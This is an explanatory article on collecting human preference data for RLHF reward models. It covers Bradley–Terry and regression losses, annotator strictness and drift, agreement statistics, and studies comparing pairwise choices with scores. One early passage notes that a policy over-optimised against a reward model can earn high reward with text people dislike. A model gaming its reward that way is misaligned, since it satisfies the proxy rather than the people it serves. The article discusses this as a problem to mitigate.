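# Collecting human preference data for reward models: why annotators compare responses instead of scoring them

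## How human choices become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which predicts how much people will like the response. Language model developers train it on human judgements, then use its rewards to train the model that will talk to users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

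The *prompt* is the request, or the conversation so far, that needs a response. An *annotator* is a person, usually paid, who judges responses to a prompt, and each of these responses is a *candidate*. The *policy* is the language model being trained. Annotators can give one response a *score* on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, without comparing it with anything, or they can make a *pairwise comparison* by picking the better of two candidates. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps any scores as supplementary data.

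### Why developers train a model instead of writing a formula

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to collect more reward, and it works most easily when someone can specify exactly what earns reward. A program can check who won a game of chess, but nobody has a program that checks whether a poem is good or an explanation is clear.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses the difficulty of writing reward functions for simulated robots and video games. For example, the reward for a robot scrambling an egg would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a rough attempt often produces behaviour that satisfies the function but isn't what the person wanted. People can still recognise the behaviour they want even when they can't specify or demonstrate it, so the researchers showed them pairs of video clips, one to two seconds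 long, and asked which was better. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, makes a parallel argument for language models, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Having people judge every response during training, without a reward model, would take too much human time. The systems that Christiano and colleagues trained needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, but with a reward model providing the rewards, people had to judge less than 1% of it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

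For language models the best-known version of the procedure is the one that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that annotators had written themselves, so that it could produce candidates worth judging. Then came three steps:

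1. The policy writes several candidates for each prompt, and annotators record which they prefer. (About 40 contractors did the annotation, and this dataset covered some 33,000 prompts.)
2. The developer trains the reward model to predict those choices.
3. The policy responds to more prompts, the reward model gives each response a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that responses with high rewards become more likely. (This used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.)

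A reward model only approximates human preferences, so a policy optimized too hard against it can produce text that earns a high reward but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted from the model it had started as. Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Some of that gain came from training on written demonstrations, but training against the reward model added a further improvement.

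By 2026 human choices are one source of training data among several. Developers also use judgements from other language models, and in mathematics they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without needing an annotator's opinion. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models, and many teams new to RLHF leave out human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. As of 2026 he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data together with the method of collecting it. Companies also tend to keep private the instructions that tell annotators what counts as better. OpenAI did publish its instructions for InstructGPT, but the document later disappeared and Lambert had to recover a copy. As a result, he says, nobody outside can check whether a commercial model reflects what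 its annotators were supposed to reward. Public knowledge of how to collect preference data therefore comes largely from a handful of papers, some of them several model generations old.

### One record, followed into training

NVIDIA, the chip maker, has released some of the largest recent public datasets of this kind. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, print several worked examples from the guidelines for their annotators. Here is one, with the two candidates condensed:

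| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Discuss the benefits of renewable energy sources. |
| Candidate 1 | Solar and wind power help against climate change and, unlike fossil fuels, do not run out. Switching to them would cut the air and water pollution that comes from extracting and burning fuel, to the benefit of public health. |
| Candidate 2 | Solar, wind and hydro power are clean. They lower greenhouse gas emissions and dependence on fossil fuels, and they save resources for later generations. |
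| Choice | Candidate 1 is better |

The guidelines explain that Candidate 1 was chosen because it is more informative about the transition to renewables and its effect on the environment. The usual training method ignores this reason and gives the reward model only the prompt, the two responses and a label marking the first as preferred.

A reward model is typically a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. It processes the prompt with Candidate 1 and outputs a reward, then separately does the same for the prompt with Candidate 2. Suppose the annotator preferred Candidate 1, but early in training the model gives it a reward of 0.3 and gives Candidate 2 a reward of 0.8. The order is wrong, and the developer needs a rule for measuring the error and deciding how far to move each reward.

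The rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 that statisticians use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It makes the chance that people prefer A to B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over all the records:

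loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the network assigned a high probability to the annotator's choice, and large when it assigned a low one.

| r(chosen) − r(rejected) | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The renewable energy record starts in the top row. Each training step raises the reward of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected one, with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability: 0.62 at a difference of −0.5, and only 0.12 at a difference of 2. Surprising choices therefore move the network most. (When annotators rank more than two candidates, the developer can break the ranking up into pairs and apply the same loss.)

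Training on a single choice of A over B would keep pushing the two rewards apart forever, because the loss never quite reaches zero. Conflicting choices stop this. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B and 27 prefer B to A, the average loss is lowest when A's reward is almost exactly 1 higher than B's. A large gap between two rewards is therefore a prediction that nearly everyone will choose the same response. It doesn't necessarily mean that response is much better, since people can be nearly unanimous about a trivial improvement.

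The formula also rests on assumptions about annotators, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. It assumes that every response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator perceives this value with some personal error and picks whichever candidate seems better to them. It also assumes that the difference between an annotator's errors on the two candidates follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Using a normal distribution instead gives a slightly different model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, so the choice of exact shape is partly a matter of convenience. The assumption of a single true value seems much harder to accept, at least for poems.

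Careless mistakes do not fit the formula well either. When two responses' scores differ by 6, the formula gives the higher-scoring one a more than 99% chance of being chosen, but people press the wrong button at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that annotators choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

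The Bradley–Terry model is easy to fit in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous language models, because each language model appears in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model on average. By contrast, a response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison, and no statistical method could estimate its value from that alone. The network therefore has to pool evidence across texts with similar features, which also allows it to give a reward to a response that no annotator has seen.

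### What the reward does and does not mean

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction. A difference of 1 means a 73% predicted chance that the response with the higher reward is preferred, but the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the answers their annotators had written averaged 0. One model that Wang and colleagues trained gave rewards between −33.50 and 2.654 on the responses in a standard test set, and a reward of −10 from that model does not by itself indicate a bad answer.

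When annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, a developer can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing the loss. For example, the developer could add 5 to the rewards for every cooking question and subtract 5 for every coding question. Wang and colleagues therefore advise comparing a response's reward only with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Such rewards can be used to choose the best of ten answers to a question, but not to discard all answers below a fixed level of quality.

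For a related reason, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Another example in the NVIDIA guidelines has the prompt "When it is 1pm in San Francisco, what time is it in Singapore?" One candidate gives 8pm and the other 10pm, but the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. The guidelines tell annotators to mark such a pair as having no valid response, and Wang and colleagues left these judgements out of the data. Without that option, an annotator would have to choose one of two false answers, and the record would not show that both were wrong.

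Lambert notes that models can still learn from well-labelled pairs in which both answers are wrong, which is plausible when one is less wrong or wrong in a more useful way. But a comparison cannot show that both answers failed. If all the policy's answers to some kind of question are false, annotators comparing them will reward the most appealing one unless they check the facts and can reject the whole set.

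### The loss for scores

With scores the arithmetic is simpler. The annotator gives a single response a number s, and training pushes the reward towards that number:

loss = (r(response) − s)²

Statisticians call this regression. If an annotator scores the first renewable energy answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and the network outputs 2.2, the loss is 0.64, and it falls to zero when the output reaches 3. Calculating it doesn't require a second response. The rewards also keep the meaning of the annotators' scale. In the NVIDIA data, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, and Wang and colleagues found that a model trained this way typically makes predictions within that range. A developer can therefore discard every response with a reward below 2, which isn't possible with Bradley–Terry rewards. Annotators can also use scores to show that both Singapore answers are worthless.

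The drawback of regression is that the loss treats every score as correct. Suppose a strict annotator gives two answers a 2 and a 3, while a lenient one gives the same answers a 3 and a 4. They agree on which answer is better, so a pairwise comparison would have recorded the same preference from both. Under regression, they give the network two different targets for each answer, and its best predictions are 2.5 and 3.5. With many annotators and random assignment, the differences in strictness average out. With one annotator per response, which is cheaper, a reward model may learn that an answer is poor when its score was low only because the annotator was strict.

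### Measuring agreement

How much this matters depends on how much annotators differ. One of two common measures is the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group, who had produced none of the data and had not gone through the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

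Such percentages are hard to interpret alone, because people who guess also agree sometimes. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 60% of items and disagree on 40%. With two options used equally often, random answers would differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20. With four options used equally often, random answers would differ 75% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.75 = 0.47. The same 60% agreement therefore gives an alpha more than twice as high. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.45 if the judgements are treated as choices between two equally common options.

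Alpha also depends on how lopsided the answers are. If annotators call nine in ten responses harmless, random answers in those proportions would disagree only 18% of the time, so an agreement rate of 85% gives an alpha of just 0.17.

On an ordered scale, alpha can also count a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. That is sensible for scores, but it means that alpha may define disagreement differently for scores and for choices, so a higher alpha for one format does not establish which format people use more consistently.

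## Why annotators give the same response different scores

People often give very different scores to identical text. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom talked to language models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. By chance, some participants typed the same prompt and got the same reply. Three people who wrote "Hello" received the same greeting and scored it 24, 100 and 1. Across 40 such cases, the highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 35 points.

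Many of the 40 prompts were greetings, which give people little to judge. But three people who asked "Does God exist?" and got the reply "yes" scored it 71, 17 and 17, and they may have disagreed about the answer. Scores can therefore differ because annotators disagree about a response, or because they agree about it but use numbers differently.

Individuals are steadier, at least within one sitting. When two models gave a participant the same reply, usually side by side, the two scores typically differed by a single point (the mean difference was 5.8). In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the same dataset for identical exchanges that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 44. One annotator had given the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because the researchers selected these cases for their large gaps,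 the cases don't show how often this happens. The researchers attribute more than half of the cases to people who had no real opinion but had to give a score.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) explain in a footnote to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* why OpenAI had annotators pick the best of four texts instead of scoring each one. People struggled to make "consistent fine-grained quantitative distinctions" when they scored texts, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. The researchers give no figures and don't explain why people struggled. Research on scoring, much of it not about language models, suggests several reasons.

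### Strict, lenient and extreme annotators

Strict annotators give the same response lower scores than lenient ones do, and the difference can be large. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports on reviewers who scored recordings of an AI agent in fortnightly batches. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the batch and the reviewer's identity together explained 16.2%.

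Annotators also spread their scores differently. Some stay near the middle of the scale, while others use only the ends. Suppose three annotators score four responses, W to Z, from 1 to 7. All three consider W the worst and Z the best, but the one who uses only the ends gives W and X the same score, and does the same for Y and Z.

| Annotator | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
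| Lenient | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Extreme | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 2.33 | 3.00 | 5.67 | 6.33 |

A reward model trained by regression on all twelve scores learns the averages in the bottom row. The averages put the responses in the right order, but the gap between X and Y is four times the gap between W and X, and three quarters of that larger gap comes from the extreme annotator's jump from 1 to 7. An annotator who uses the ends of the scale has more influence on the average than one who stays in the middle.

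The averages are in the right order because every annotator scored every response. With one annotator per response, W might go to the lenient annotator, who gives it 4, and X to the strict one, who gives it 3. The model would then learn that W is better, though none of the three annotators thinks so. There are six pairs of responses and nine ways to assign annotators to each pair, which makes 54 cases. The worse response gets the higher score in 6 of them and the two tie in 5, so about a fifth of the cases give the wrong order or none.

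### Standardising each annotator's scores

A common remedy is to subtract each annotator's mean from their scores and divide by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

standardised score = (score − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation

The strict annotator's scores have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so a score of 2 becomes (2 − 3.5) / 1.12 = −1.34.

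| Annotator | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Lenient | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Extreme | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | −1.23 | −0.63 | 0.63 | 1.23 |

The strict and lenient annotators now agree exactly, and the extreme one no longer dominates. With one annotator per response, none of the 54 cases gives the wrong order and only 2 are ties. Those ties remain because the extreme annotator gave W and X the same score, and did the same for Y and Z, so no arithmetic on the scores can recover a difference within either pair.

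The method looks better in this example than it usually would, because all three annotators scored the same responses. Annotators usually score different responses, so an annotator's mean depends on how good those responses are as well as on how strict the annotator is. Suppose one annotator gets four bad answers and scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3, while another gets four good ones and scores them 5, 6, 6 and 7. Both use the scale in the same way, but standardising turns each set into −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, which ranks the best bad answer above three of the good ones.

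Kirk and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an imaginary optimist, who gives two responses 75 and 70, and a pessimist, who gives them 20 and 5. The pessimist may just use the slider differently. But they may also come from a community that all the models serve badly, and then standardising would erase a real complaint. We can't tell which from the scores alone. In the PRISM data, the 21 models ranked in practically the same order whether or not the scores were standardised. But those rankings average over a thousand scores per model, while a reward model often has to learn from responses that one person scored once.

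A single correction per person also assumes that a strict annotator is strict about everything. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, the reviewers differed on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether an event, such as the video freezing, had happened. Wang and Shah (2018) argue in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that people's scoring habits are usually too complicated to correct by shifting and rescaling their scores, and that there are often too few scores per person to estimate even the right shift and scale. They quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

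Kreutzer and colleagues (2018), however, found that normalising helped with scores of machine translations. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 people in Thailand answer the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes. They then trained a network to predict the answers of one half of the group from those of the other. On a five-point scale, the network needed 44% fewer people than a simple average did to predict equally well. On a two-point scale, it needed almost as many. The network probably has an advantage because it can learn who tends to score harshly and allow for it, which an average can't do. But everyone in this experiment answered every question, which annotators of preference data rarely do. Standardising seems safest when each annotator has scored many randomly assigned responses.

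### Drift during and between sessions

Standardising with one mean per person also assumes that each person's typical score stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists both strictness and drift among the classic, well-documented errors of essay markers. If an annotator's typical score slides from 5 in the morning to 4 in the afternoon, their mean for the day is 4.5. Subtracting it leaves the morning's scores half a point too high and the afternoon's half a point too low.

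What an annotator has just read can also affect their scores. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones in a row. This is one person's impression, but earlier studies of product reviews and hate speech reported similar order effects.

Drift can also happen between sessions. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, and each labelled 80 items twice without being told. One gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80, and the other on 67. The share of recent examples that the second annotator called annoying rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. The study used labels instead of scores and had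 only two annotators, but the result suggests standardising scores by session as well as by person where there are enough of them.

Comparisons avoid much of this inconsistency because the annotator judges both responses at the same time and in the same mood. For developers who need scores, *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on all batches. This makes it easier to tell whether a change in scores comes from the responses or the reviewers.

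### Scores that bunch near the top

When most responses are decent, scores cluster near the top of the scale. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to score qualities of their favourite model's response, such as how well written it was, and the scores clustered towards 100. This was partly because participants had already picked that response as the best. The scores that Bansal and colleagues (2024) collected for language model responses were also skewed.

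When an annotator's scores bunch together, many responses tie. If two fluent answers both get 5 out of 5, a reward model trained by regression gets the same target for both, even if the annotator could easily have chosen between them. Standardising the scores doesn't break these ties, and it can exaggerate the few differences that remain. If an annotator gives nine answers a 5 and one answer a 4, the mean is 4.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the 4 becomes −3, even if the annotator had only a minor objection to that answer.

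A finer scale helps only as far as people can use it accurately. Participants in PRISM gave identical replies slightly different scores, so Kirk and colleagues recommend treating gaps of less than 5 to 10 points out of 100 as ties. With a threshold of 5, about 20% of PRISM's pairs are tied.

### One number for several qualities

An overall score combines accuracy, style, completeness and other qualities, and annotators weigh these differently. Suppose two annotators agree that answer P deserves 5 for accuracy and 2 for style, and that answer Q deserves 3 for accuracy and 5 for style. An annotator who weights accuracy at 70% and style at 30% gives P a 4.1 and Q a 3.6. One who reverses those weights gives P a 2.9 and Q a 4.4.

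Comparisons do not solve this problem, because the first annotator would choose P and the second would choose Q. Checking whether people repeat their own judgements does not solve it either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and each can apply their own meaning consistently. One person's weights can also shift. An annotator in PRISM scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

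### The same experts using both formats

Measuring how much scale use matters requires the same people to judge the same items both by scoring and by comparing. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, though for aesthetic judgement rather than chat responses. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists and 50 paintings in each of three categories (flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting). They judged brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality separately, which was meant to keep them from weighing criteria differently within a single score.

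The experts first studied reference paintings that illustrated each level of a 1-to-5 scale, and they could look at these again at any time. They then scored every painting on each quality, which produced 3,750 scores. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of paintings from the same category and could declare a tie. They compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, which produced 45,900 judgements.

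Even with this help, the experts' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Some of this variation may be due to the paintings, since the three panels saw different ones, but each set contained good, medium and poor works.

| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
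| Krippendorff's alpha on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.309 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total time, all experts | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

Kendall's W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. But the comparisons had more data behind them, because each expert compared each painting about 24 times on every quality and scored it only once. The researchers say that W was still higher for comparisons when they equalised the number of judgements. Alpha is the fairer test, since they converted the scores into implied choices and measured both formats on the same pairs.

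Part of the difference in alpha may come from the coarse scale. An expert who spread 50 paintings evenly over five levels would tie 225 of the 1,225 pairs, including some where they had a preference. The experts also always scored first, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them. The experiment is good evidence that people who agree fairly well about order can use a scale very differently, but comparing improved agreement only modestly and took about fifteen times as many hours.

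### What scores offer in return

Scores can reveal that every candidate failed, as with the two wrong answers about the time in Singapore. They can also be turned into a ranking, but a ranking can't be turned back into scores. (Standardising gives up some of this advantage, since a standardised −1 means only that a response was below that annotator's average.)

Zhao and colleagues used a few scores to anchor their comparisons. For each category and quality, they picked three to six paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on, kept them close to those scores, and used the comparisons to score the rest. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores then gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 on the 1–5 scale, compared with 0.28 without the anchors. The anchors work because several experts agreed on them. A single score of 2 is much weaker evidence that a response is bad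 when we don't know how strict the annotator is.

Scores also contain some information about order even when nobody has compared the responses. Suppose the strict and lenient annotators from the earlier example score one response each out of X and Y, assigned at random. If the lenient one gets Y, the scores are 6 for Y and 3 for X, a gap of 3 in the right direction. If the lenient one gets X, the scores are 5 for X and 4 for Y, a gap of 1 in the wrong direction. Wang and Shah prove that someone who picks the higher-scored response more often when the gap is wider will do better than chance, whatever the annotators' habits, as long as each annotator gives better responses higher scores. One version of their rule is right 56% of the time here, a small gain over chance, while either annotator could have picked Y correctly by seeing both responses. Wang and Shah also limit their argument to careful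 work such as peer review. They note that in quick crowdsourced tasks, people's scores may not match their own rankings, and ranking is often easier and faster.

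## Is comparing more reliable than scoring?

Developers started using comparisons before anyone had done much to test their reliability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) names the best-known early uses, including work by Christiano and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues, and says that nobody had evaluated how reliable those judgements were. Three studies have tested comparing against scoring, two of them from before chatbots became popular. Their results conflict, partly because they measure different things: whether people are right, whether they agree with one another, and whether they give the same answer twice.

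### Seven tasks in two versions

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay (here 20 cents). Each experiment had 100 participants, who got one of two versions at random. In the scoring version, they answered each question with a number, such as the distance between two American cities. In the comparing version, they saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer.

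To measure both versions the same way, the researchers turned the numbers into choices by checking which of a person's answers to two consecutive questions was larger. They counted a tie as half a mistake.

| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines* | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
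| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results* | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(The tasks with an asterisk have no right answers, so their percentages show how often participants contradicted one another.)

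People who compared did better on every task, by 2 to 29 percentage points. This seems odd at first, because scoring two things also ranks them, so scores should contain all the information in a comparison and more. Information theory has a rule to this effect, the data processing inequality: processing data cannot add information about the thing you want to estimate.

On the distance task, people can't have compared distances by silently estimating each one and checking which number was larger, so that rule doesn't settle the matter. When people gave estimates, the orderings their numbers implied were wrong 46% of the time, little better than a coin toss, while people who chose directly were wrong 17% of the time. Someone can picture a map and see that Boston is further from Miami than from Chicago without having much idea of either distance. Differences in strictness can't explain the gap,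 because each ordering came from one person's answers, and someone who overestimates every distance by 50% still puts them in the right order.

The tagline task is probably the most relevant to preference collection, though, because people were judging short pieces of writing for originality, clarity and relevance. The gap there is only 2 points, compared with 5 for the search results and an average of about 12 on the five factual tasks. Much of the advantage may therefore come from asking people for quantities they are bad at estimating, such as sound frequencies. The researchers give no margins of error for these percentages, and with about 50 people per version, a 2-point gap could easily be chance.

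The times also need some care, because they cover the whole task. People who compared saw two questions at once, so they may have had only about half as many answers to give. If so, they were quicker per answer on four of the tasks and slower on taglines, circles and search results. (Zhao and colleagues' painting experts were also slightly slower per judgement when comparing, at roughly 8 seconds against 7.)

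### How much quieter comparisons have to be

Making fewer mistakes per answer isn't enough to make comparisons the better choice, because a comparison carries less information than a score even when it is right. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out which format gives better estimates of quality once all the judgements are in. They assume that item *j* has a true quality w_j, and that people perceive it with normally distributed errors:

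score of *j* = w_j + error, where the error has standard deviation σ_c

annotator picks *j* over *k* if w_j − w_k + error > 0, where the error has standard deviation σ_o

The second line is Thurstone's model, the close relative of Bradley–Terry. Suppose annotators make n judgements, spread evenly over d items or over all pairs of them, and n is large. Theorem 1 gives the mean squared error per item, assuming the best possible method of estimation and the least favourable set of true qualities:

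scores: error = d σ_c² / n

comparisons: 0.0008 κ · d σ_o² / n ≤ error ≤ (5 / κ²) · d σ_o² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o))

B is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. So Φ(2B/σ_o) is the chance that an annotator picks the best possible item over the worst possible one, and κ shrinks as that chance rises.

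The errors from comparing and scoring grow with the number of items and fall with the number of judgements at the same rate, so a bigger project doesn't favour either format. The choice depends on how noisy a single judgement is in each. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) extended this result in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* to a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry, and again found that the two errors differ only by constant factors.

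Those constants are very loose, however. κ can't exceed 1/4, so 5/κ² is at least 80. The theorem guarantees that comparisons win only when σ_c² is more than 80 times σ_o², which means that scores must be about nine times as noisy as comparisons (√80 ≈ 8.9). Even that is the most favourable limit, where all the items are so alike that every comparison is a coin toss. With more distinct items the guarantee requires much more:

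| Chance of picking the best item over the worst | κ | Scores must be noisier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the limit) | 0.25 | 9 |
| 84% | 0.13 | 17 |
| 98% | 0.022 | 101 |

Conversely, the theorem guarantees that scores do better if comparisons are at least 71 times as noisy. It doesn't settle the cases in between, which presumably include most real tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds for comparisons are loose when items differ a lot relative to the noise, so the true threshold could be far below nine. The theorem shows that comparisons do better when their noise is low enough, but nobody can use it to choose a format for a particular task.

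The researchers then reanalyzed their own data from the three tasks that had right answers and enough overlapping comparisons. They drew five people at random from each version, estimated all the quantities from those people's answers, and repeated this 100 times. Kendall's tau measures how well the estimated order matches the true one, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, scores |
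|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order than scores on all three tasks. They halved the squared error for distances, where scores had been much worse, but made no real difference for spelling. For piano notes, the gap in squared error was 0.064, which is small next to the standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, so it is little evidence of a difference.

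Two choices in the analysis may have affected these results. The researchers rescaled all the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, which gives comparisons a fixed scale they otherwise lack. They also fitted the scores without correcting for each person's scoring habits, so standardising each person's scores might have narrowed the gap.

Shah and colleagues show that the choice of pairs also matters. If only one pair links two groups of items, that pair is the only evidence of how the groups relate, and the bound on the error grows with the cube of the number of items instead of the square. If no pair links them, the comparisons give no information about how the groups relate. Preference datasets contain many unlinked groups because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so reward models are trained under less favorable conditions than the theorem assumes.

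### When the scale itself is distorted

Collecting more scores averages out noise but doesn't correct a distorted scale. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, study a setting in which a system sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward, much as a chatbot answers a single prompt. They assume that average scores rank the actions correctly but distort the gaps between them. For example, if people report the square of the true quality, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and is harder to detect through the noise. In the worst case, halving the policy's shortfall takes 16 times as many scores. With undistorted comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, it takes only four times as many comparisons.

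This looks like a strong argument for comparing, but it assumes that comparisons escape the distortion. When Ji and colleagues apply the same distortion to both formats, in a case with just two actions, the advantage disappears:

(scores needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25 σ²

Average scores here lie between 0 and 1, so scores need fewer samples than comparisons whenever their noise has a standard deviation of 2 or less, which is twice the length of the scale. The researchers conclude that the theoretical case for comparisons depends on comparisons being less biased than scores, and they infer from the success of systems such as InstructGPT that this is probably true. I think that inference would be weak on its own, since the success of a system trained on comparisons doesn't show how well it would have done with scores. The model also leaves out differences between strict and lenient annotators,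 which are the usual practical reason for avoiding scores.

### Students judging translations

A study of translation gives less support to comparisons. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had two systems translate TED talk sentences from German into English. They selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed in quality according to an automatic measure. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 students compared the pairs, with "no preference" as an option. A quarter of the items appeared twice so that the researchers could also check whether each student gave the same answer both times.

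They measured both kinds of agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| Judgements included | Between annotators, scores | Between annotators, pairs | With themselves, scores | With themselves, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, scores as given | 0.231 | 0.239 | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| All, scores standardised | 0.282 | – | 0.401 | – |
| Most self-consistent annotators, scores standardised | 0.506 | 0.391 | 0.553 | 0.726 |
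| Least contested items, scores standardised | 0.324 | 0.352 | 0.385 | 0.572 |

On the full data, the two formats are about equally reliable. Standardising the scores raised agreement between annotators, and this was the only statistically significant difference in agreement. Comparisons have no equivalent correction, so annotators' individual biases stay in the data.

The large lead for scores in the third row depends on how Kreutzer and colleagues filtered the data. They removed annotators who often contradicted themselves, using a different cut-off for each format, which left 8 of the 16 scorers and 5 of the 14 comparers. When they instead removed the most contested translations, keeping at least 70% of the items, comparisons had a slightly higher alpha than scores. Alphas for scores and for pairs also aren't strictly comparable.

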